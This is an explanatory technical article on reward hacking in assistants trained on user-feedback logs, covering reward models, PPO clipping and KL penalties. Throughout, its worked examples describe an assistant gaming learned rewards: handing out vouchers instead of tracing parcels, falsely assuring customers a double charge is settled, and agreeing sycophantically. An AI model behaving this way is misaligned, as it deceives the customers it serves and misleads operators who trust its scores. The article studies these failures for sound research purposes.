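# Reward hacking in assistants trained on chat logs, and what PPO clipping and KL penalties do to limit it

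## The training loop and the terms it uses

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises an AI system's training score without serving the score's purpose. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that better-rewarded actions become more likely. A chat assistant's actions are its replies. No one can write a formula for a good reply, so developers usually train a second model to predict which replies people will approve of, and use its predictions as the reward. In the established version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters indicate their approval by comparing replies. A company with a deployed assistant can also use its stored conversations with customers, which contain votes, emoji reactions and complaints.

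Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue for that second source, user feedback, from Meta's experience with its own chatbot. Raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, which may miss the goals and contexts of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues concede that a user's reaction is only a proxy for satisfaction. Where the proxy differs from what the user needs, training on it makes the assistant worse at meeting that need. Developers commonly limit this in two ways. Clipping, which is part of an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), restrains how much each update changes the assistant. The KL penalty lowers the reward according to the assistant's total distance from the model it started as.

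### The loop, step by step

An online shop's support assistant receives a message from a customer whose parcel has not arrived. In this simplified example, its only two options are to open a trace with the carrier, which will take several days, or to apologise warmly and issue a £5 voucher. The assistant's *policy* is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible replies, given the conversation so far. In this example, the policy gives the trace a probability of 0.9 and the voucher a probability of 0.1. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

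The loop begins when the shop stores its conversations and searches them for *user signals*, which are anything it can read as approval or disapproval. In this example, the signal is a click on a thumbs-up button. Such signals are rare. At Meta, Han and colleagues found a heart reaction on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Since most replies draw no reaction and nobody has read a newly written reply, the shop trains a *reward model* on the stored examples to predict the signal from a conversation and a candidate reply. In the parcel conversation, the model might predict a 0.8 chance of a thumbs-up for the voucher reply and 0.5 for the trace. These predictions are the *learned reward*. The shop wants the customer to receive the parcel or the money back, and this is the *true objective*. The shop uses the learned reward as a substitute because it can compute it for any reply immediately,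 whereas it finds out about the parcel days later, if at all.

Next, the current version of the assistant, say version 41, writes a few thousand answers to customer messages from the logs, and the reward model scores them. While training adjusts the policy on this batch, an unchanged copy of version 41 serves as the *sampling policy* (the "old policy" in the PPO literature), meaning the version that wrote the batch. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one to four adjustments per batch as common. The adjusted policy becomes version 42 and writes the next batch.

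Some conversations are easier than others, so a reply's raw score is a poor guide to whether it should become more likely. Training therefore uses the *advantage*, which is how much better a reply scored than the policy's average in the same situation. Version 41 averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53 on the parcel complaint. The voucher's advantage is +0.27 and the trace's is −0.03, so the update makes vouchers more likely and traces less likely. In practice, PPO trains an additional network to predict the average at each token, while some later algorithms sample several replies to the same message and average their scores.

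Testing and release complete the training loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this cycle at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interaction with its coding assistant, turns users' reactions into reward signals, updates the model, runs it through test suites, and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, and conversations with the new version supply the data for the next one. Meta checked its models with an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of three versions and comparing how often they left hearts. Such a test confirms that the signal has risen with real users, but because it measures the same signal that training aimed to increase, it cannot on its own reveal a gap between that signal and the true objective.

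The shop has such a gap because customers vote within a minute of reading the reply, when the voucher is already in their account and the trace has produced nothing. The reward model correctly predicts that vouchers earn more votes, and the updates follow the advantage. After some weeks the assistant hands vouchers to most customers with missing parcels and traces few of the parcels. The learned reward has risen while the true objective has fallen, which is called *reward hacking*. This can happen without any intention on the assistant's part or a malfunction in any step of the loop. A rise in the learned reward is not always hacking. If the assistant begins to explain delivery times more clearly and customers vote for that, both quantities may rise together, so the learned reward alone can't show whether hacking has occurred.

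### Stored logs and fresh replies

Some projects train on a fixed archive of conversations. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) gathered 14,232 pairs of user input and reply from more than 40 dialogue models, trained new models on that archive alone, and only then let people talk to them. Training this way lets a company examine a new version before any customer uses it.

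The weakness is that reward estimates are noisy where the archive holds few examples. The models in that experiment estimated the future reward of each possible next word and favoured the highest estimate. Suppose twenty replies all deserve 0.5, and the estimates for the rare ones are off by up to 0.3 in either direction. The highest estimate will then probably be near 0.8 and belong to a rare reply. If the model could try this reply on people, it would get a disappointing reaction and correct the estimate. Because it learns only from the archive, it never gets that correction, and training pushes it towards the replies for which it has the least evidence.

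Letting the policy write fresh replies removes only part of the problem, because the scoring of those replies may still be based on old data. In the shop's loop, version 41 writes new answers, but the reward model that scores them learned from reactions to earlier versions. Version 41 might write a reply with a dozen apologies in it. If no stored conversation contains anything similar, the reward model's training data doesn't show how to score such a reply. The reward model may have learned that apologies go with thumbs-up, in which case the score could be very high.

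Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, described this as a distributional shift and tested a remedy. They kept collecting human judgements of the current policy's output and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. On one summarisation task, raters preferred the policy trained with fresh judgements to the one trained only on the original judgements 71% of the time, and the latter often wrote inaccurate summaries. Fresh judgements made no clear difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. They tentatively attributed this to how little data those tasks need.

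Work on real user conversations falls at several points between the two arrangements. Meta trained a reward model on past user reactions and used it to score new replies written by the policy. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports improvements from a fixed set of user conversations and predicts "major gains" from a loop in which a deployed model keeps learning, but does not test one. Cursor runs such a loop on a five-hour cycle, and the model in training is nearly always the one that produced the data. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They give no comparison to support this, but it agrees with the reasoning about archives.

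Fresh conversations correct a reward model's errors in predicting the user signal, but not flaws in the signal itself. In the shop, the reward model already predicts the thumbs-up well, so a thousand new votes for vouchers would only confirm its scores.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

If the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar replies, a natural precaution is to measure how unfamiliar the policy's replies have become. The fixed point for the measurement is the *reference model*, a frozen model that is usually the one training started from. For the shop it is the version from launch day, which opens a trace with probability 0.9 and issues a voucher with probability 0.1. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With π for the policy and ρ for the reference model, its formula is

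KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y) × ln [ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible replies y to a given conversation. For each reply, one divides its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model and takes the natural logarithm. One then averages these logarithms, giving each reply the weight that the policy gives it. The unit is the nat.

Suppose training has moved the shop's policy to a probability of 0.5 for each reply. The trace contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.294 and the voucher contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.805. Their sum, the divergence, is 0.511 nats. A single reply can contribute a negative amount, as the trace does here, but the total is never below zero, and is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. A language model can write too many different replies to sum over them all, so training estimates the divergence from replies the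 policy has just sampled.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With the reference model first, the same numbers give 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. If the policy issued vouchers every time, the divergence would be ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats with the policy first, but infinite with the reference model first, because the reference model still opens traces and the policy never does.

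The KL penalty normally uses the first order, with the policy's own replies as the weights. The penalty therefore depends on what the policy writes now and how rare that was at the start. Dropping a good reply adds to the penalty only through the replies that replace it. If the policy always gave a reply to which the reference model assigned a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence would be 6.9 nats, three times the figure for the voucher. A reward hack that was already common at the start incurs a smaller penalty.

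### What each limit compares

Jaques, Gu and colleagues penalised KL divergence from a frozen pre-trained model in *Sequence Tutor* (2016) because they could not write fully trustworthy rewards for melodies and molecules. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty in training on chat logs, and Ziegler and colleagues combined it with PPO and a learned reward. Many current systems use successors of PPO such as GRPO, GSPO and CISPO, which all keep a form of clipping, according to Lambert's comparison.

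Clipping compares the policy with its previous version. For each token in the batch, PPO divides the probability under the policy in training by the probability under the sampling policy. It stops rewarding further change once this *probability ratio* has left a band around 1, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that the advantage favours. Each new batch comes from a new sampling policy, so the ratio starts from 1 again and small permitted steps can add up. If each of the shop's two replies is a single token and every update multiplies the voucher's probability by 1.2, nine updates raise that probability from 10% to 52%. Each update moves the policy at most 0.015 nats from the previous version, but the final policy is 0.55 nats from the reference model.

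The KL penalty compares the policy with its starting point, so it measures the whole 0.55. Schulman and colleagues also tried a different KL penalty inside PPO, as an alternative to clipping. That penalty took the two models in the reverse order and measured the distance from the sampling policy, so it did not penalize total drift.

A training run does not have to include both PPO clipping and a KL penalty. Meta's run used a KL penalty with an optimiser other than PPO, which samples four replies and trains on the best of them. Lambert reports that many developers have switched off the KL penalty when training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers.

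Clipping and the KL penalty don't correct the learned reward, which in the shop example is 0.8 for the voucher and 0.5 for the trace. Clipping spreads the shift towards vouchers over more updates, and the KL penalty can stop it at some distance from the launch version. But the reward will keep favouring vouchers until the shop changes what it rewards, for instance by counting parcels that reach their owners.

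## Turning conversation logs into a reward

Besides thumbs-up clicks, the shop's logs contain emoji reactions, thanks and complaints in the customer's next message, questions customers had to ask twice, transfers to a human agent, the outcome of each case, and the dates customers came back. The shop has to choose which of these the reward model will predict.

### The available signals

Votes and emoji reactions are fairly easy to interpret, but they are rare. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 conversations with a Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction and found only 65 clicks on the dislike button, 199 complaints and 187 dismissals, but 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. It also found 756 "skims", in which the user sent the next message too soon to have read the reply. Its detection rules are based on the messages around explicit dislikes,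 so even the common signals partly reflect the habits of the few people who click dislike.

Written praise is rare too. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers at Meta used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Praise made up 1.25% of the messages, while 31% were retries of an earlier request. Satisfied users often just leave, but unfortunately so do dissatisfied ones. Hong and colleagues sampled 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of the conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint.

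A support desk can also count transfers to a human agent and the outcomes of its cases. Outcomes are closest to the shop's true objective, but they arrive days late, and a dozen replies may have contributed to each. Return visits can be measured even for users who never click. Han and colleagues found that new users had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week when the share of first-day replies they marked with a heart was 10 percentage points higher. The same increase in the share marked thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share marked thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These correlations don't show that earning more hearts would bring more people back, because people who enjoy chatting with an assistant may both leave hearts and come back.

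| Signal | How common | Delay | Who supplies it | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Very rare | Seconds to minutes | Users who bother to click | Pleasing at first sight, as with the voucher |
| Emoji reaction | Very rare | Seconds to minutes | Mostly users in friendly or personal chats | Warmth and farewells |
| Sentiment of the next message | Rare | One message | Users who carry on | Fishing for thanks |
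| Repeated or rephrased question | Common | One message | Users who still hope for an answer | Making users give up |
| Transfer to a human agent | Depends on how easy it is to ask | Minutes | Customers who know they can ask | Hiding the way to an agent |
| Case outcome | One per case | Days or weeks | Whoever closes the case | Closing cases early |
| Return visit | Known for every user with an account | Days or weeks | All users, including silent ones | Leaving work unfinished so that users must return |

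Most of the shortcuts in the last column are inferences from what each signal counts, not observed failures. For example, if the shop penalises repeated questions because they suggest the customer still needs help, a reply that makes customers give up scores as well as one that solves their problem.

The reward also depends on how feedback is recorded. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a code-completion tool that records a rejection unless the programmer presses Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spends eleven seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it, the tool still records a rejection. Training on these records would favour suggestions that people can approve quickly.

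### Who reacts, and to what

A missing reaction is not a negative one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the relation as

Y = Y* × T

where Y* is 1 if the user was satisfied, T is 1 if the user was disposed to react, and Y is 1 if the log contains a reaction. Suppose that 70% of customers are satisfied with each of two replies about returning a parcel. One reply sets out the address in a block, and half of the satisfied customers copy it. The other explains the procedure in conversation, and 2% of the satisfied customers copy it. The log then shows copying after 35% of the first replies and 1.4% of the second. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as a failure will score the address block 25 times higher, although customers liked both equally.

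Such a bias does the most harm when it favors one possible reply to a message over another, for example because that reply is easier to copy. Training uses the advantage, which compares replies in the same situation, so a habit that affects every reply on a topic largely cancels out.

Wang and colleagues correct for the bias by training a second model to estimate how likely each reply is to draw a reaction. This lets them estimate the share of silent users who were satisfied, which in the example is 54% for the address block and 70% for the explanation. They prove that the correction is unbiased if the second model's estimates are right. The log alone can't confirm that they are, because satisfaction of 70% with half of the satisfied customers copying leaves the same record as satisfaction of 35% with all of them copying. Their experiments simulated the reactions on public datasets with known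 preferences, so the method still needs testing on real users.

A user's reaction to one message can also reflect what came before it. Meta's users often left a heart as they closed a pleasant conversation, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the shop, a customer who votes for "Glad that's sorted!" may be thanking the assistant for the trace it opened ten messages earlier. The reward model correctly learns that cheerful closing lines go with votes in the stored conversations. But the customer was happy before the closing line, so a policy that says goodbye earlier won't make more customers happy.

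Users cannot see some errors when they react. If the assistant promises a refund within three days and the shop takes fourteen, the customer rates the reply before learning that the promise was wrong. Meta's heart-based reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. A later signal, such as a second message about the same refund, would contain the information users lacked when they voted. People also tend to reward agreement with their own beliefs. For this reason, Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, as customers always do in these logs.

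Users sometimes judge a reply accurately but want something the operator does not. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising the assistant for complying with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further.

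Deleting awkward records changes the incentive. Suppose the shop drops every conversation in which the customer swears. If a hundred customers with lost parcels get a plain answer, 60 vote it up and 40 vote it down. If a hundred get an evasive answer, 40 vote it up, 10 vote it down, and the other 50 swear. The evasive answer pleases fewer people, but after the deletion its approval rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, against 60% for the plain answer. Training now rewards the policy for being evasive, with no penalty for making customers furious. Cursor had this kind of trouble after it discarded invalid tool calls (faulty requests to run a program) from its training data. The danger comes from filtering on what happened after the reply. A filter on the language of the customer's first message is safer in this respect, since no later reply can change that message.

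### Two losses for training a reward model

A reward model learns by reducing a *loss*, a number that is larger the worse its predictions were. For single reactions, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if the user reacted and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of a reaction. If the model predicts 0.8 for the voucher reply, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the customer clicks and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if not. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when p equals the actual frequency of clicks, so the score estimates the probability of a click.

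When someone has compared two replies to the same message, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply a score r and derives the probability of a win from the difference d between the scores, as σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the voucher scores 2.0 and the trace 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model gives an 82% probability that the customer chooses the voucher. The loss is 0.20 if the customer chose the voucher and 1.70 if the customer chose the trace.

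Adding 100 to both scores would leave this loss unchanged, so scores for different messages need not be comparable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training a social chatbot through 15 versions, reports a practical consequence. Average scores did not reliably identify the requests the chatbot handled badly, because the scores often reflected style and conversation length.

Comparing two replies to the same message removes some of the biases of single reactions, because an easy question or a cheerful customer can't explain why one reply was preferred. But users normally see only one reply, so logs contain few comparisons unless the company shows some users two. Han and colleagues tested how well a model can learn without comparisons. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A model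 trained on these single labels with binary cross-entropy was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The test favoured the single labels, because each came from a rater who had seen both replies, and it didn't simulate users who give no reaction or who heart a farewell.

Random disagreement between judges seems to do little harm in training. For *CharacterFlywheel*, three annotators judged each pair of replies from a sample of user traffic. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair did about as well as models trained only on unanimous pairs. The noise did more harm in evaluation, where it hid an improvement. Training on unanimous pairs raised a model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% when measured against unanimous judgements, but accuracy stayed at 59.0% when measured against randomly chosen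 single judgements. Averaging over many examples removes random disagreement but not a bias that most users share.

Reward models also go out of date. The chatbot's reward model picked the preferred reply only 50–55% of the time on interactive conversations collected after its training data. Retraining it with the new data raised this to 63–67%.

### What a score means after upsampling

When one reply in a thousand gets a heart, a model that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time. Developers therefore often upsample, or increase the share of, positive examples. Meta's training set for hearts contained a million examples, and a tenth of them were positive.

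Upsampling inflates the scores, but they can be corrected using odds, p / (1 − p). The odds of a heart are 0.001 / 0.999, or 1 to 999, in the traffic and 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9, in the training data. Upsampling has multiplied the odds by 111, so the correction divides the odds of each score by 111. For example, a score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 1/111, a probability of 1/112 or about 0.9%. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a true rate of 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 to 7.5%. This assumes that the company sampled at random within the positive and negative examples, and that the scores match the frequencies in the training data.

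The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a method that only picks the best of several replies doesn't need it. But it can change which of two policies has the higher average score. Suppose all of one policy's replies score 0.5, while another policy's replies score 0.9 half the time and 0.05 the other half. The first policy has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.475. With corrected scores, the expected share of replies that earn hearts is 0.9% for the first policy and 3.8% for the second. PPO raises the average score, so uncorrected scores could move training toward the policy that users like less.

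The reward's scale also matters when a developer subtracts a KL penalty or adds other rewards. If β is set for scores between 0 and 1, the penalty would overwhelm corrected rates that mostly lie below 0.01.

### Learning from what users write back

A company can learn from a thumbs-down that something was wrong, but a message such as "I asked for the refund by cheque" also shows what to change. Liu and colleagues looked for such messages in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where visitors compare models. They hand-labelled 109 conversations, marking each follow-up message as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of criticism: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, or asking for missing information. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback.

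Extracting feedback automatically was much less reliable. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini instructions and examples and had it label whole conversations. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback messages. When it also had to separate praise from criticism, 26% of its praise labels and 30% of its criticism labels were correct. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, but newer models still have trouble with the related task of predicting a user's reaction from the conversation and the reply. Hong and colleagues tested 26 general-purpose models on this task. The best overall, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the replies that users had liked and 62% of those they had disliked. A reward model trained on real feedback recognised 82% of the liked replies and 72% of the disliked ones. A company that asks a general-purpose model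 to judge its logs may therefore overestimate how satisfied its customers are.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the feedback improves a model. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on new replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to old requests. In some runs, GPT-4o-mini could see the user's criticism when it wrote the reply. For comparison, they also used a method called KTO to train on the original replies, labelled only as "praised" or "criticised". The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both, but the scales differ.

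| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original replies, labelled praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests whose first answer drew criticism | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
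| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the criticism gave the best results on the short questions, but on the detailed requests it did worse than using new replies to random requests and left Vicuna below its starting point. Results from the LMSYS logs were similar, except that the criticism did not help Mistral on MT-Bench either. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to supply what users left unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini's ability rather than from the users, since new replies to random requests raised Mistral's WildBench score by 75 points without any feedback. These runs used no reward model, so they test how much useful information the feedback contains, not whether a policy would exploit it.

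*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports better results from WildChat. In its first method, *user-guided rewrites*, the model revises its earlier reply using the user's follow-up, and the revision and the original form a training pair. The second method also uses requests that had no follow-up. A language model summarises each user's past messages into a *persona* of up to five preferences, such as a liking for statistics. The model in training writes 64 replies to a request, an existing reward model scores them based on the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a pair. Both methods use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, measured against a reference model.

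OpenAI's o3 model compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original replies to 100 users, simulating each user's preferences. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on user-guided rewrites raised this to 52.0%, and training with persona-based rewards raised it to 51.3%. Ten people preferred these trained models to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, respectively. But training with the same reward model and no personas also reached 47.9% in the o3 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that involves no particular user, personas made almost no difference (77.9% against 77.0%). Most of the second method's gain therefore came from the existing reward model, and the users' histories added a smaller, user-specific improvement. A further experiment raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, but its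 criticism came from simulated users who pointed to errors that human experts had already marked, which made it more dependable than criticism from real customers.

The two studies reached different results on whether a rewrite should use the user's criticism. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, models trained on rewrites guided by that criticism won 52.0% of comparisons, against 46.3% for models trained on rewrites from scratch, though the gap on AlpacaEval was half a point. One possible reason for the difference is that the same small model wrote both kinds of rewrite, whereas the stronger model used by Liu and colleagues could often do well without the user's criticism. Filtering may also have contributed, since the rewrite method gained 23.4 points in the user-based evaluation with its quality filters and 2.5 without them.

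### Cleaning the logs

That difference is strong evidence for cleaning the data, although part of it may come from how the researchers built their dataset. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. A user's "make it longer" may therefore follow a reply that was already long, and a filter has to remove mismatches that a company's own logs would not contain.

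The researchers first dropped non-English conversations, conversations of more than ten turns, and users with fewer than three or more than a hundred conversations. They then kept a rewrite only if the reward model scored it at least as high as the original reply and the original was at least 1,878 characters long, because short replies tend to go with unclear requests. A support desk would need to change these rules, because many of its best replies are short and the three-conversation minimum removes customers who tried the assistant once and left annoyed.

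Using a reward model as the filter blocks harmful or mistaken feedback, but it keeps users' corrections only when the existing reward model scores them highly. If that model overvalues length, the filter may discard rewrites that were shortened at users' request, which are the records that could have corrected the bias. People could detect this by reading a sample of the rejected rewrites.

Labelling a doubtful record is often safer than deleting it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labels each user reaction as positive or negative and separately judges whether it was fair. If the assistant followed its instructions and the engineer objected anyway, the record stays negative but is also labelled "unreasonable". The developers can then lower the record's weight. They would also need to check whether one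 version of the assistant receives more of these labels than another, because a policy could gain from replies that make justified complaints look unreasonable.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) bases its reward on words such as "thanks" and "redo" in the user's next message. To give doubtful reactions less weight, it shrinks the reward when that message has little to do with the previous exchange. In a test without this safeguard, the system's estimates of what users wanted grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

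Cleaning the logs can't add information missing from the signal. Meta's users rarely left hearts on refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the records responsible, but saw only a marginal improvement. They kept the records and relied on a separate reward for safety.

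## How optimisation amplifies a flaw in the reward

A reward model can score nearly all of an assistant's replies sensibly and still cause reward hacking, because training changes which replies the assistant writes. An invented example with only three kinds of reply can be worked out exactly.

A customer tells the online shop's assistant that the shop has charged her twice. In 50% of such conversations, the launch version solves the problem by cancelling the second charge. In 48% it recites the refund policy, and in 2% it falsely assures the customer that everything is settled. The learned reward is 1 for a solution, 0 for a recital and 2 for a false assurance. The true value of a reply, or how well it serves the true objective, is 1 for a solution, 0.2 for a recital and −1 for a false assurance. A recital helps a little, but a false assurance does harm because a customer who believes it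 stops asking for her money.

### Three replies under training

The calculation uses an idealised training algorithm, the natural policy gradient. Each update multiplies every reply's share by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. With small steps, each share grows at a rate equal to the reply's learned reward minus the policy's current average reward. The average starts at 0.5 × 1 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.54, so the false assurance initially grows at a rate of 1.46 and the solution at 0.46, while the recital shrinks at a rate of 0.54.

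*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives a simpler form of this rule, with the reward in place of the advantage. The two forms are equivalent because subtracting the average changes every share by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The rewards from successive updates then add up in the exponent, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes out. After a training time t, which is the step size multiplied by the number of updates, the result is

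share at time t = starting share × exp(t × learned reward) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 100%. At t = 1, for example, the solution has 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359, the recital 0.48 × 1 = 0.48, and the false assurance 0.02 × 7.389 = 0.148. Dividing by their sum, 1.987, gives 68%, 24% and 7%.

| Training time t | Solves the problem | Recites policy | Falsely assures | Average learned reward | Average true value |
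|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 35% | 4% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 68% | 24% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 21% | 1.12 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 31% | 1% | 68% | 1.68 | −0.37 |

The learned reward rises throughout, but the true value peaks just before t = 1 and ends far below where it started. The early gains come from making poor replies rarer. By t = 0.5 the recital's share has fallen by 12.7 percentage points, with 10.7 going to solutions and 2.0 to false assurances. Between t = 1 and t = 2 it falls by another 15.0 points, but 13.3 of those go to false assurances. At about t = 1.6 the average learned reward passes 1, the score of a solution. From then on a solution has a negative advantage, so training makes it rarer even though it is still just as useful to the customer.

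False assurances are rare at the start, but this gives little protection. The ratio of false assurances to solutions begins at 1 to 25 and grows by a factor of 2.7 per unit of training time, so the two are equally common at t = 3.2. If false assurances had been ten times rarer at the start, they would have become as common as solutions at t = 5.5.

An accuracy test before training would not have given much warning either. Suppose the shop samples pairs of replies from the launch version, each pair containing two different kinds of reply, and checks whether the reward model scores the more valuable one higher. It does so for 92% of pairs, because most pairs consist of a solution and a recital. When the replies come from the policy at t = 4, the same reward model ranks less than 1% of pairs correctly, because nearly every pair contains a false assurance.

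### When a behaviour grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition for this kind of growth. They analyse training with a KL penalty, where the optimal policy follows the same formula with t = 1/β. Training makes a behaviour more common if the average of exp(t × reward) is higher among the starting model's replies that show it than among those that don't. When optimisation is weak, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards, but when it is strong, a few very high rewards can outweigh many low ones.

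As a result, a behaviour can become rarer before it becomes more common. Suppose 10% of the assistant's replies promise a refund by a certain date. Of these, 95% score 0 and 5% score 3, while every reply without a promise scores 0.5. Replies with a promise average only 0.15, so their share falls to 9% by t = 0.5. But those that score 3 keep becoming more common, which raises the share to 12% at t = 1 and 46% at t = 2. A developer who checked only at t = 0.5 would conclude that training discourages promises.

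Shapira and colleagues also tested the condition on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

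### How real training differs from the calculation

A language model computes its probabilities from internal scores called logits. The natural policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the advantage, which at the start is +0.46 for the solution, −0.54 for the recital and +1.46 for the false assurance. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each step by the reply's current share, according to a derivation in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022). The steps are then +0.23, −0.26 and +0.03, so the false assurance, which is rare at the start, initially spreads much more slowly than in the table. It still has the highest reward, so its advantage stays positive and its logit keeps rising.

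Training also has to sample a reply before reinforcing it. In a batch of 3,000 replies to double-charge complaints, a false assurance with a 2% share would appear about 60 times. A shortcut with a share of one in a million would appear about once in 333 batches. A reply that starts with a share of zero would stay at zero, even in the idealised calculation, because the update in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) only multiplies existing shares. The replies the starting model already writes therefore affect which reward flaws training can exploit.

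The calculation treats the double-charge complaint in isolation, but a language model uses the same parameters in every conversation. If training teaches it to give false assurances about payments, it may start giving them about parcels too.

### Where the error comes from

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the learned reward, but that reward no longer tracks what the developer wants. Lambert considers it an open question which errors in the training process cause this. The answer matters to a company deciding whether to collect more data, because more data would correct only some of them.

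The false assurance may score 2 because of a misleading cue. In the stored conversations, the phrase "everything is settled" mostly follows a real solution, as do the cheerful closing lines that earned votes, so the reward model scores it highly whether or not it is true. More logs of the same kind would only strengthen the association. The shop needs records of false assurances and of how customers reacted when they later discovered the truth.

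The score may also be too high because there are too few examples. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe a case with three options, where the first is the best and the other two are equally bad. The data contain a thousand comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Since judges are inconsistent, the third option has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it does, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the third option's score rises, so the best fit puts that score infinitely far above the first option's. A policy trained on these scores would choose a bad option every time.

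More data can correct this error. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons. For a chat assistant, the new data must include the kinds of reply that the policy has begun to write.

Alternatively, the reward model may correctly predict that customers approve of false assurances when they read them. More reactions of the same kind would then only confirm the score, as with the votes for vouchers.

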